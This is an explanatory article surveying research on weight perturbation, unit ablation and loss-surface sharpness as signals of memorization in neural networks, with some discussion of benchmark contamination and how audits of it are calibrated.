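# Weight perturbation as a test for memorization in neural networks

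## What memorization means and what an audit signal must do

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using weights, numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the training examples. Weight perturbation means changing those numbers after training, for instance by adding random noise, rounding them or setting some to zero, and then measuring how far performance falls. Engineers routinely round weights or set them to zero to make models smaller. Weight perturbation has also been proposed as a test for memorization. If slight changes ruin a network's performance, the network may have memorized its training data instead of learning a rule that holds for new data.

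Such a test would be most useful to an auditor who has a model's weights but no test questions known to be absent from its training data. That situation is common. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the company's decision to stop reporting scores on a benchmark of 500 programming problems from public code repositories. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human-written fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken.

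Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test private only keeps its questions out of the training data. The model may still have read the documents the questions were based on, learned how a forecasting question turned out, or seen thousands of problems built on the same template. A model with web access can also look up answers during the test. A perturbation test still needs inputs on which to measure the damage, but in principle it could use inputs the model has already seen.

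### Four things called memorization

Training loss measures how wrong a model's outputs are on its training examples, so a low value means a close fit. The generalization gap is the difference between the model's performance on those examples and on new ones from the same source. An auditor without a clean test set can compute only the training loss, which can be low whether the model learned a rule or memorized the examples.

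Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave the standard demonstration of memorization. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels. One network got 100% of the training images right in both cases. On new images it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing would give. Random labels follow no rule, so the network must have stored them. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, define memorization as the behavior of networks trained on noise. The stored labels do little to determine a network's predictions on new images. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that fit the same random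 labels still disagree substantially on images they never saw.

Fitting random labels is an experimental condition, though, and real training sets are mostly sensible. For those, Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a score for each single example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here S is the training set, x_i is an example in it with label y_i, and S^{\i} is the same set without example i. A is the training procedure, which is random and so produces a somewhat different network h on each run. If networks label a blurry photograph of a heron correctly 95% of the time when it was in their training data and 15% of the time when it was not, its memorization score is 0.80. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorized when its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. In expectation, the average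 score over a training set equals the generalization gap, so the scores divide the gap among individual examples.

A high memorization score is not necessarily a fault. Feldman argues that a class like "bird" contains many subpopulations, and that a training set of n examples will include some of them only once. If such a subpopulation makes up roughly 1/n of the data, memorizing its lone example improves accuracy on its other members. If the lone example is an outlier or mislabeled, memorizing it gains nothing. The training procedure cannot distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorize both. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested this on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. About 32% of its training examples scored 0.3 or more, and removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same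 size. Estimating the scores took 2,000 training runs, each on a random 70% of the data. An auditor with one finished network cannot do that, so a substitute that needs less computation is appealing.

In language models, memorization usually means reciting training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a string extractable if the model, given the words that preceded it in the training data, continues with exactly that string when it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right digits, the number is extractable.

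Text that a model is likely to recite can have a low Feldman score. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the score to text by training 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. An old news notice in capital letters scored 0.65. Formulaic bulletins about stock options, which had many near-identical copies, scored about 0.04, because leaving out one copy changes almost nothing. Yet Carlini and colleagues found that models are most likely to recite heavily repeated text.

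A model can also continue a passage correctly without having memorized it. GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the passages in Carlini and colleagues' test, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. Tests with short prompts can also miss much of what a model has memorized. The largest model in that study reproduced 33% of the test sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

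Finally, benchmark contamination means that test items were in the training data, but the network may not have retained them. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training data of small language models up to 144 times each. For a model of 124 million weights, the advantage on those questions disappeared after further training on clean text, about five times the amount that a common scaling rule recommends for a model of that size. Exposure can still help under other conditions. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, gave models private facts needed to answer particular test items and compared each item's results with and without that exposure, which is Feldman's subtraction applied to halves of a benchmark. Accuracy rose by 3.2 to 10.7 points, and some of the gain survived when the questions changed form.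 So a contaminated model may have forgotten the items entirely, or may benefit from them without reciting them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that most passages of Books3, a collection of books in the training data of Meta's Llama models, cannot be extracted even from Llama 3.1 70B, although the same model has memorized the whole of the first Harry Potter novel.

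### Shortcuts

A network can also fail on new data without memorizing anything. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. One classifier recognized cows by the grass they stood on and failed on cows at the beach. Another, meant to detect pneumonia, identified the hospital from a metal token in the X-ray and relied partly on how common pneumonia was there.

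Feldman's score does not detect this kind of shortcut. A network trained without one of the cow photographs still labels it correctly by the grass rule, so that photograph's score is near zero. The generalization gap on ordinary test photographs may also be near zero. A shortcut is often simpler than the rule the designers wanted, so if memorization makes a network fragile, we would expect a network with a shortcut to be fairly robust to weight perturbation.

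### What gets perturbed

Some tests for memorization alter the input. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts given to eight code-writing models in small steps and recorded the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. The idea is that a memorized answer depends on the exact wording of the prompt. They acknowledge that a large drop may also mean the model lacked the knowledge to handle the altered prompt.

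Input perturbation leaves the network unchanged and examines its behavior around one input. The methods considered here alter the network internally, which changes what it computes for every input. An experimenter can add noise to the activations, the numbers that units pass forward as the network runs. Unit deletion, or ablation, fixes the output of a neuron or a group of neurons at a constant, usually zero. An experimenter can also change the weights themselves by adding random noise, pruning (setting chosen weights to zero) or quantization (storing weights in fewer bits, which rounds them). A network may tolerate reworded questions but fail under weight noise, or the reverse, so results from input perturbation are not evidence about the other kinds.

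For weight noise the measurement is short enough to write out. Let θ stand for the trained weights, L for the average loss on some set of examples, ε for a random vector and σ for the size of the noise. The damage is

$$D(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]-L(\theta)$$

that is, the average loss over many random disturbances minus the loss without any. Researchers call a network sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move, and flat if it does not.

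### Who is under judgment, and how to grade the test

What D measures depends on the examples used to compute L. If they are a broad sample of data, D describes the whole model. If they come from one benchmark, D might reveal something about that dataset when compared with its value on a similar set of questions. If they are a single passage, D tests that passage. Success at one of these levels does not imply success at another. If a language model memorized a thousand passages out of a billion, an average over its training data would not reveal them. Similarly, a clear difference between two whole models may come from a minority of their examples and leave the rest undecidable. Single items are hard for other methods too. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for membership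 inference (deciding whether an item was in the training data) to be reliable on an average item.

Two figures measure how well any such test separates memorized cases from clean ones. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized case gets a higher fragility score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. ROC AUC summarizes performance across all possible cutoffs, but an auditor has to pick one. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that the test flags as memorized at that cutoff.

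Even a low false positive rate can make most of a test's flags wrong when few items are memorized. Suppose a model memorized 100 of 10,000 items, and a test catches 80% of the memorized ones with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 memorized items and 495 clean ones, so about six flags in seven are wrong. Setting the cutoff also requires clean cases, because a rise in loss of 0.3 can't be interpreted without knowing how the loss on clean cases changes under the same noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls for contamination audits to record the cases they used for calibration and an analysis of false positives. An auditor who could not find trustworthy test data may also struggle to find trustworthy calibration data.

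### The argument for the signal

The case for reading fragility as memorization rests on five premises:

1. Memorizing takes more weights, or more precisely set weights, than learning a rule.
2. Random damage therefore hurts memorized performance more than rule-based performance.
3. The measurement does not depend on irrelevant features of the network, such as the scale of its weights or the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusted them).
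4. Nothing else produces the same fragility.
5. The effect is large enough to judge one model or one item.

Counting bits supports premise 1. A random choice among ten labels carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. To fit random labels on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a network must therefore store about 166,000 bits, and each further image adds about 3.3 more. A rule takes the same number of bits however many examples it covers. Harutyunyan (2023), in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, proves that if the weights carry little information about the noise in a set of labels, the network must get some minimum share of the noisy training labels wrong. Weights also have limited capacity. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-style models, which memorized real text until they reached capacity and then began to replace particulars with general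 patterns. Experiments on network size support the premise only in part. Arpit and colleagues found that the best network for handwritten digits had to be larger when some training inputs were noise, but on CIFAR-10 with random labels they saw no relation between network size and performance on new images.

The argument for premise 2 is roughly that if the fine digits of the weights store the particulars, noise erases these first, because it wipes out every digit smaller than itself. A rule that serves thousands of examples can work with coarse settings. Image classifiers that fit random labels do lose accuracy sooner than ordinary ones when experimenters delete their units. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, add that rules and particulars can occupy different directions in the space of weights. Fisher information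 measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small move in a given direction. Projecting trained weights onto the directions where it is highest affected general performance and memory of the noisy examples differently. This makes the premise plausible, but a projection onto chosen directions is much more selective than random noise.

Counting the bits needed to store labels does not show how easily damage to the weights would erase them. The CIFAR-10 network in the random-label experiment had about 1.65 million weights. If each could hold 3.6 bits (a figure for a different kind of network, so only a rough guide), the random labels would fill less than 3% of the network's capacity. With that much spare room, the network could store each label several times, which would help the labels survive damage. Memorization and the general rule may also share computation. In the language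 models that *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined, the network appeared to work out the general answer first and then use those intermediate steps to produce the memorized wrong label. If so, damage to the rule would damage the memory too.

Premises 1 and 2 support an inference from memorization to fragility, but the auditor has to infer memorization from fragility. Premises 3 and 4 are meant to justify that reverse inference. They are easiest to defend when the auditor compares networks that have the same design, size and training and differ only in how much they memorized, since a difference in fragility then has few other explanations. Such sets of networks rarely exist outside a laboratory. Premise 5 is a matter of degree, because two groups of networks can differ clearly on average while their scores overlap too much to tell which group a single network belongs to.

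An auditor who concludes that a fragile model has memorized relies most on premise 4. Concluding that a robust model has not memorized requires premises 1 and 2 to hold for every kind of memorization that matters, including memorization of the rare examples that Feldman argues a good network should memorize.

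## Deleting units and adding noise to activations

The clearest evidence that random damage hurts memorized performance more than rule-based performance comes from image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained three kinds of network on data with varying shares of the labels shuffled, then disabled more and more of each network's units. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and Morcos and colleagues treated each filter's outputs at all positions, called a feature map, as one unit.

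### Random deletion and scaled noise

Morcos and colleagues set more and more units to zero in random order, measured accuracy at each stage, and repeated this with ten different orders. In the digit network they deleted units from every layer, and in the convolutional networks only from the last three. Accuracy plotted against the share of units deleted gives an ablation curve. The area under the curve summarizes robustness in a single number, which is larger when accuracy falls slowly. They measured accuracy on the training data, because a network fitted to fully shuffled labels is already at chance on test data. Every curve therefore started near 100% and ended at chance.

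In all three kinds of network, accuracy collapsed sooner after training on shuffled labels. However, a network trained with a larger share of shuffled labels sometimes withstood deletion better than one trained with a smaller share. The measure distinguished networks with the smallest and largest shares more reliably than it ranked those in between.

Morcos and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to all units at once in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They scaled the noise to the variance of each unit's output over the training set, because noise of a fixed size would swamp units whose output barely varies and hardly affect units whose output varies widely. Networks trained on shuffled labels were again more fragile.

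Both experiments disturbed activations and left the weights alone. This distinction matters less for deletion than for noise, because fixing a unit at zero has the same effect as zeroing all its outgoing weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Noise scaled to the unit's output also grows tenfold, so it does the same damage as before. Fixed-size noise on the weights does not scale this way, so its damage can change, and the results for activations do not automatically carry over to it. Deletion results also depend on the constant used, since fixing a feature map at its average output did more damage than fixing it at zero.

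### Networks trained on correct labels

To find out whether the pattern also appears in ordinary training, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical design on the unmodified CIFAR-10 data. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The five that generalized best were more robust to deletion than the five that generalized worst. Across all 200, the networks fell into two clusters, with an abrupt change in robustness between them. The researchers thought this change might be an artifact of the solutions that training found. Within clusters, too, more robust networks tended to have smaller generalization error.

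In a separate experiment, the closest to what an auditor would want, Morcos and colleagues trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). The area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. This setting had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, and was in the top five in 83% and the top ten in 98%. Random choice would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was one percentage point below the best available. As they trained a digit network, the area began to shrink when training loss and test loss began to diverge.

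These are strong results for a measure that uses no test data. But the learning rate may have affected robustness and generalization separately, in which case neither would explain the other. The correlation is also with test accuracy, and Morcos and colleagues did not check which training examples any of the 192 networks had memorized. They describe both uses as proofs of principle on simple datasets.

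*AL2* (2020) applied the same measure to a training method that adds a loss term on the activations. The areas were mostly consistent with other signs of generalization. At one stage of training, networks with and without the extra term performed about equally well and neither was overfitting, yet the area was larger with the term. The larger area could be an early sign of the difference that appeared later or a direct effect of the training method on the measure, and an auditor with one finished network could not tell which.

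### The description-length argument

Morcos and colleagues give what they call a rough intuition for the result. A network that memorizes a label for every input should have a longer minimum complete description than one that finds the structure in the data. It should therefore use more of its capacity and rely on more of its units. Deleting units at random should then reduce its performance more, because each deleted unit is more likely to be one it relies on.

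A footnote adds the condition that the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity. If it memorized with 1% of its units and left the rest idle, most random deletions would remove only idle units.

Their own CIFAR-10 network seems to violate this condition. The layer sizes they list imply about 7.8 million weights. At the earlier estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, a full set of random labels would fill well under 1% of the network's capacity, and yet shuffled labels made it fragile. A likely explanation is that training spreads memorized labels over many units even when it could pack them into a few. If so, the fragility comes from how training happens to store the labels, and description length alone does not predict it. (Formal generalization bounds based on description length are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

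### Dropout protects memorized labels

Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network with enough capacity could still memorize by storing the same information in several units. It would need only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training.

They trained networks to classify digits with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, some on true labels and others on fully random ones. Deleting units up to the dropout rate used in training reduced training accuracy almost not at all in either group. Soon after that point, the networks trained on random labels began to fail, and they were much more sensitive to further deletions than the networks trained on true labels.

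A simple model shows why copies delay the damage. Suppose each memorized label sits in c separate units and survives as long as one of them does. Deleting a random fraction f of the units then destroys the label with probability of about

$$P(\text{label lost})\approx f^{\,c}$$

If a network stores one copy of each label, deleting 20% of its units loses 20% of the labels. With three copies, deleting 20% of the units loses only 0.8% of the labels, deleting half loses 12.5%, and deleting 80% loses about half. An auditor who deleted only a small share of the units would therefore conclude that a network with three copies had memorized little. Measuring label loss across the full range of deletion rates is more informative, but the auditor needs to know whether the developer used dropout, and at what rate, to interpret the results.

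Dropout made memorization harder in these experiments. Networks with random labels took longer to train and reached worse solutions at higher dropout rates. But dropout does not prevent memorization. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues trained a classifier with a dropout setting of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong, and it still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels.

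### Batch normalization changes the measure

Batch normalization rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of examples. Most convolutional networks of the period used it because it makes training faster and more stable. Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalization and found that it made them consistently and substantially more robust to deleting units. An older network could therefore look like a memorizer beside a newer one just because it lacks batch normalization.

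Part of the extra robustness may reflect less memorization. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that learned arithmetic from examples, some with wrong answers. Batch normalization left the memorizing neurons in place but gave their outputs less weight than those of the neurons that computed the rule. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) found that batch normalization reduced the damage that deleting one unit did to its most affected class, while accuracy on new images stayed about the same. Contrary to premise 3, the response to deletion changed there with little change in generalization.

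### Units that matter for one class

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues deleted one unit at a time from an image classifier and measured accuracy on new images, both overall and for each class, because an average can conceal effects on individual classes. They used two standard classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes.

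Deleting a unit that responded to beds lowered AlexNet's overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% when deleted, although no single deletion lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. With 365 classes of equal size, losing 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

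Removing the five units that mattered most to a class cut accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten cut it by more than 40%. Removing the same number of units at random had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues also deleted random directions, which are mixtures of many units, and found them less specific to single classes than individual units.

The network need not have memorized anything for this to happen. A unit that detects beds is part of a rule that works on new photographs, but the rule is fragile because deleting that one unit removes much of the network's ability to recognize bedrooms. An auditor who tested the network on a benchmark made up mostly of bedrooms might find its performance unusually sensitive to damage and wrongly conclude that it had memorized the benchmark. This is a counterexample to premise 4, at least for tests on narrow sets of inputs.

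### Whether memorized labels sit in separate units

If networks stored memorized labels in dedicated units, an auditor could look for those units directly. Maini and colleagues tested whether they do by deleting units one at a time. For a given training image, they used gradients (the rates at which the loss changes with each weight) to find the unit whose removal would raise the loss most on that image and least on other training images. They deleted that unit and repeated the search until the network changed its answer. In a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, changing the answer took an average of 5.1 deletions for mislabeled images and 15.7 for correctly labeled ones. Accuracy on the remaining training images was also about 10% higher after the deletions for mislabeled images than after those for correctly labeled ones.

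These units were scattered across many layers, and units critical to correctly labeled images were distributed similarly. Earlier work had placed memorization in the last few layers. To test this, Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labeled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave the wrong labels for nearly all the mislabeled images. Since the retrained layer had never trained on those images, the other layers held enough information to reproduce the labels.

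The deletion count also works as a test for single items. It distinguished mislabeled images from correctly labeled ones with an ROC AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.87 and 0.93 for two methods that track how examples behave during training. Random damage has not been shown to perform this well on single items, but the deletion count requires a separate search for each image. Maini and colleagues also averaged each image's count over 30 random training runs, which an auditor with a single network cannot do.

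They then tried to produce the separation by design. In *example-tied dropout*, some units are always active, and each training example also has a few units of its own that are active only for that example. After training, the experimenter deletes all the example-specific units. The table gives accuracy before and after the deletion for networks trained with 10% wrong labels. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

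| Dataset | Mislabeled training images | Correctly labeled training images | New images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

Most of the supposedly correct labels that these networks no longer predicted belonged to ambiguous or unusual images, and some were errors in the original data. The units that stored the wrong labels therefore also stored unusual examples of the kind Feldman expects a good network to memorize. This result applies to networks built to separate memorization from generalization. In ordinary networks, Maini and colleagues found unusual examples even harder to trace to particular layers than mislabeled ones.

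#### Arithmetic networks

Arithmetic makes the question easier to study because researchers know what the rule looks like inside the network. Doshi and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours. The training data contained half of all possible sums, and 35% of these sums had wrong answers. The networks learned all the wrong answers and still got nearly every new sum right. A neuron that contributes to the rule has weights that rise and fall in a regular wave, so the researchers ranked neurons by how wavelike their weights were. Deleting the least wavelike neurons first made the network lose the wrong answers and keep the rule, while deleting the most wavelike first had the opposite effect.

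Doshi and colleagues also explain why the rule should withstand random deletion. The solution needs about 49 wave frequencies, and 500 neurons are enough for roughly ten at each frequency, so when one neuron is deleted, others with the same function remain. A memorized answer lacks this redundancy. This explanation supports premise 2 more directly than the description-length argument does, because it identifies the source of the robustness.

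The separation is less clean in Liu and Lu's *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (2026), which trained ReLU networks of many widths on addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. When many of the answers were wrong, the networks often failed on new sums. Keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights raised test accuracy to nearly 100%, even for networks trained with 80% wrong answers. The networks had therefore learned the rule, but the memorized answers interfered with their output. The removed part of the weights could still reproduce many of the wrong answers.

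Liu and Lu also tried selecting whole neurons, ranking them by the regularity of their waves and, separately, by a score for the largest contribution each could make to the output. Keeping only the best neurons on either ranking improved test accuracy far less than filtering the frequencies of the full network. Many neurons evidently carried part of both the rule and the memorized material, so deleting one damages both. Filtering frequencies avoids this problem, but it was possible only because Liu and Lu already knew the mathematical form of the rule. When they applied a version of the filtering to a transformer, the design behind current language models, accuracy on wrong answers fell from 100% to 36.8% and accuracy on new sums rose from 76.8% to 87.8%.

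#### Random strings and ordinary stories

Language models show a similar contrast between kinds of memorized text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once each and 100 items that were repeated 128 times. The repeated items were ordinary stories in one version and stories with random strings of tokens attached in the other. The researchers then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text and deleted them. With the better of two search methods, this removed the random strings and did little harm to the model's general ability. Ordinary stories were harder to remove, and trying to remove them hurt performance on new text more.

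When Ghosal and colleagues let repeated text change only certain neurons and all other text change only the rest, the model learned less well. The general neurons also came to depend on the memorizing ones, so deleting the memorizing neurons hurt performance on new text. A method closer to example-tied dropout, in which shared neurons learn from all text, did better. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the neurons reserved for memorization closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories.

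### Class structure under shuffled labels

After training on shuffled labels, a network that fails on new images might have lost the ability to tell the classes apart, or its inner layers might still separate the classes without the network using this in its answers. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer. The probe groups the training images by the same corrupted labels the network was trained on, and finds the directions in which the layer's activations vary within each class. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions best fit that image's activations.

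Randomizing 80% of the MNIST labels changed about 72% of them, because some random labels are right by luck. The network trained on these labels scored about 32% on new digits, while the probe on its best layer scored about 83%. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the same corruption, the figures were 20% and 44%. The corrupted labels still contained information the probe could use. Among the images labeled "3", about 28% were threes and each other digit made up only about 8%, so averaging over many images reveals the true class.

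As a control, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the same probe to untrained networks with random weights. At all but low levels of corruption, this probe was also more accurate than the trained network's own outputs. Training usually raised the probe's accuracy in at least one layer, but the MNIST network with 80% corruption was one of the exceptions. Its 83% is therefore evidence that memorization did not destroy the class structure already present in the images, but not that training added any.

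Ketha and Ramaswamy's *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) tracked the probe's accuracy through training. Early on, it mostly rose with the network's test accuracy. As the network went on to fit the wrong labels, its test accuracy dropped steeply, while the probe's usually fell less and leveled off higher. Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the weights of the final layer with one direction per class, computed from the layer before it. In most of the networks, this improved test accuracy immediately, with no further training. ResNet-18 was the main exception, and at lower levels of corruption the change lowered its test accuracy.

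Replacing a whole layer often helped here, even though it is a far larger change than the noise in a typical perturbation test. The effect of a disturbance depends on its direction as well as its size, and averaging over random disturbances does not show which directions would remove memorized labels and leave the rule. A fragile network may still have learned a rule, since several of these networks contained one that their answers did not reflect.

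### Which memorization the two premises cover

None of these studies counted the weights that memorization uses, so their support for premise 1 is indirect. In the deletion experiments, a mislabeled image depended on about a third as many units as a correctly labeled one. This can still be consistent with premise 1 if each arbitrary label adds a few units of its own while correctly labeled images share a large common set. Memorizing more labels would then use more units, and deleting a few units would be enough to remove any one label. Liu and Lu's networks do not fit this explanation well, because memorized answers and the rule occupied the same neurons.

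Premise 2 is well supported for arbitrary labels that make up a large part of the training data, in networks of one design trained without dropout. The support weakens as the memorized share of the data shrinks. If 10% of the labels are wrong and deletion makes the network forget all of them and nothing else, training accuracy falls by only 10 points. If 0.1% are wrong, it falls by 0.1 points, which would be too small to distinguish from the variation between random deletion orders.

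It also weakens the more the memorized material resembles everything else the model has learned. Ghosal and colleagues could remove random strings from their models with fairly little damage to the models' other abilities, but they could not do the same with ordinary stories. Leaked benchmark questions are usually well-formed text on familiar subjects, so they are more like the stories.

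## Sharpness and why rescaling the weights changes it

Weight noise moves every weight a little, whereas deleting a unit removes part of the network outright. The damage from noise therefore depends on how the loss changes around the trained weights. If we picture the loss as the height of a landscape and the weights as a position in it, training ends near the bottom of a valley, which has steep walls at a sharp minimum and gentle ones at a flat minimum. Researchers have several ways to summarize the valley's shape as a single number, but rescaling the weights can change the most common of these measures enormously without changing what the network computes.

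### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

The damage D(σ) defined earlier, the average rise in loss under random noise of size σ, is also called average-case sharpness. Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, set it beside worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the trained weights:

$$S_{\max}(\rho)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\,[L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)]$$

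Here δ is a change to the weights and ‖δ‖ is its length.

Both quantities depend on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The top eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries, which equals the sum of all the eigenvalues.

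To see how noise relates to the trace, expand the loss around the trained weights, writing g for the gradient:

$$L(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\approx L(\theta)+\sigma\,g^{\top}\varepsilon+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}H\varepsilon$$

The entries of ε are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the gradient term averages to zero. In the last term, products of two different entries also average to zero, while each squared entry averages to one. Only the diagonal of H is left:

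$$D(\sigma)\approx\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

This holds for small noise, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. At a minimum, the gradient is zero and the weight change of length ρ that raises the loss most points along the Hessian's top eigenvector, so worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ²λ_max. Away from a minimum, a step of length ρ along the gradient g raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖, which exceeds the curvature term when ρ is small. Worst-case sharpness then mostly measures how far training was from finished.

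The trace and the top eigenvalue can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose two networks each have a million weights. The first has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at zero, while the second has all its eigenvalues at 0.001. Their traces are 100 and 1,000, so random noise raises the loss ten times as much in the second network, but the worst step of a given length raises it 100,000 times as much in the first.

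### Why researchers expected flat minima to generalize

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber made an early case for flat minima. In 1997 they defined a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ..." (quoted in Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*). Small changes to the weights within such a region have little effect on the error, so the weights can be written with fewer digits. Their argument then relies on the principle of minimum description length, which holds that models that take fewer bits to describe generalize better.

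If the curvature of the loss along one weight is h, an error of δ in that weight raises the loss by about ½hδ². To keep the rise below a tolerance τ, the error must stay below √(2τ/h). Quadrupling the curvature halves the permitted error, so the weight needs one more binary digit of precision. This connects sharpness to premise 1, that memorizing takes more weights or more precisely set ones. If arbitrary labels require more precise weights, they should also make the minimum sharper.

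Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to modern networks in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech and photographs, using either small batches of 256 examples or large batches of a tenth of the training data. Both batch sizes gave at least 98% accuracy on the training data, but the large-batch networks were 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points less accurate on test data.

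"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" measured sharpness by letting each weight w move by up to ε(|w| + 1) and searching approximately for the largest rise in loss. With ε at 0.001, the large-batch networks were between 9 and about 220 times sharper than the small-batch ones. Their loss rose steeply only in a small share of directions, perhaps 5%, and was fairly flat in most others.

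However, a larger difference in sharpness did not always mean a larger loss in accuracy. On handwritten digits, the large-batch network was about 170 times sharper than the small-batch one but only 0.2 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the shallower of two networks was only 9 times sharper when trained with large batches, but 3.1 points less accurate. The small-batch and large-batch networks had fitted the same correct labels almost perfectly, and Keskar and colleagues did not test which examples either group had memorized. They ruled out overfitting in the usual sense, because test accuracy did not peak and then decline during training.

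Their explanation was that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys. Later work disputed the role of batch size. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports experiments that traced the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) cites an earlier observation that small-batch training ended farther from the starting weights. If small-batch and large-batch networks differed in weight size, a sharpness measure that depends on weight size could differ between them for that reason.

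W. Ronny Huang and colleagues made a related argument about volume in *Understanding Generalization Through Visualizations* (2020). They trained a network to fit the training data while giving wrong answers on other examples, which produced weights that generalize badly. The low-loss regions around these weights were far smaller than those around the weights that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training is very unlikely to land in one by chance.

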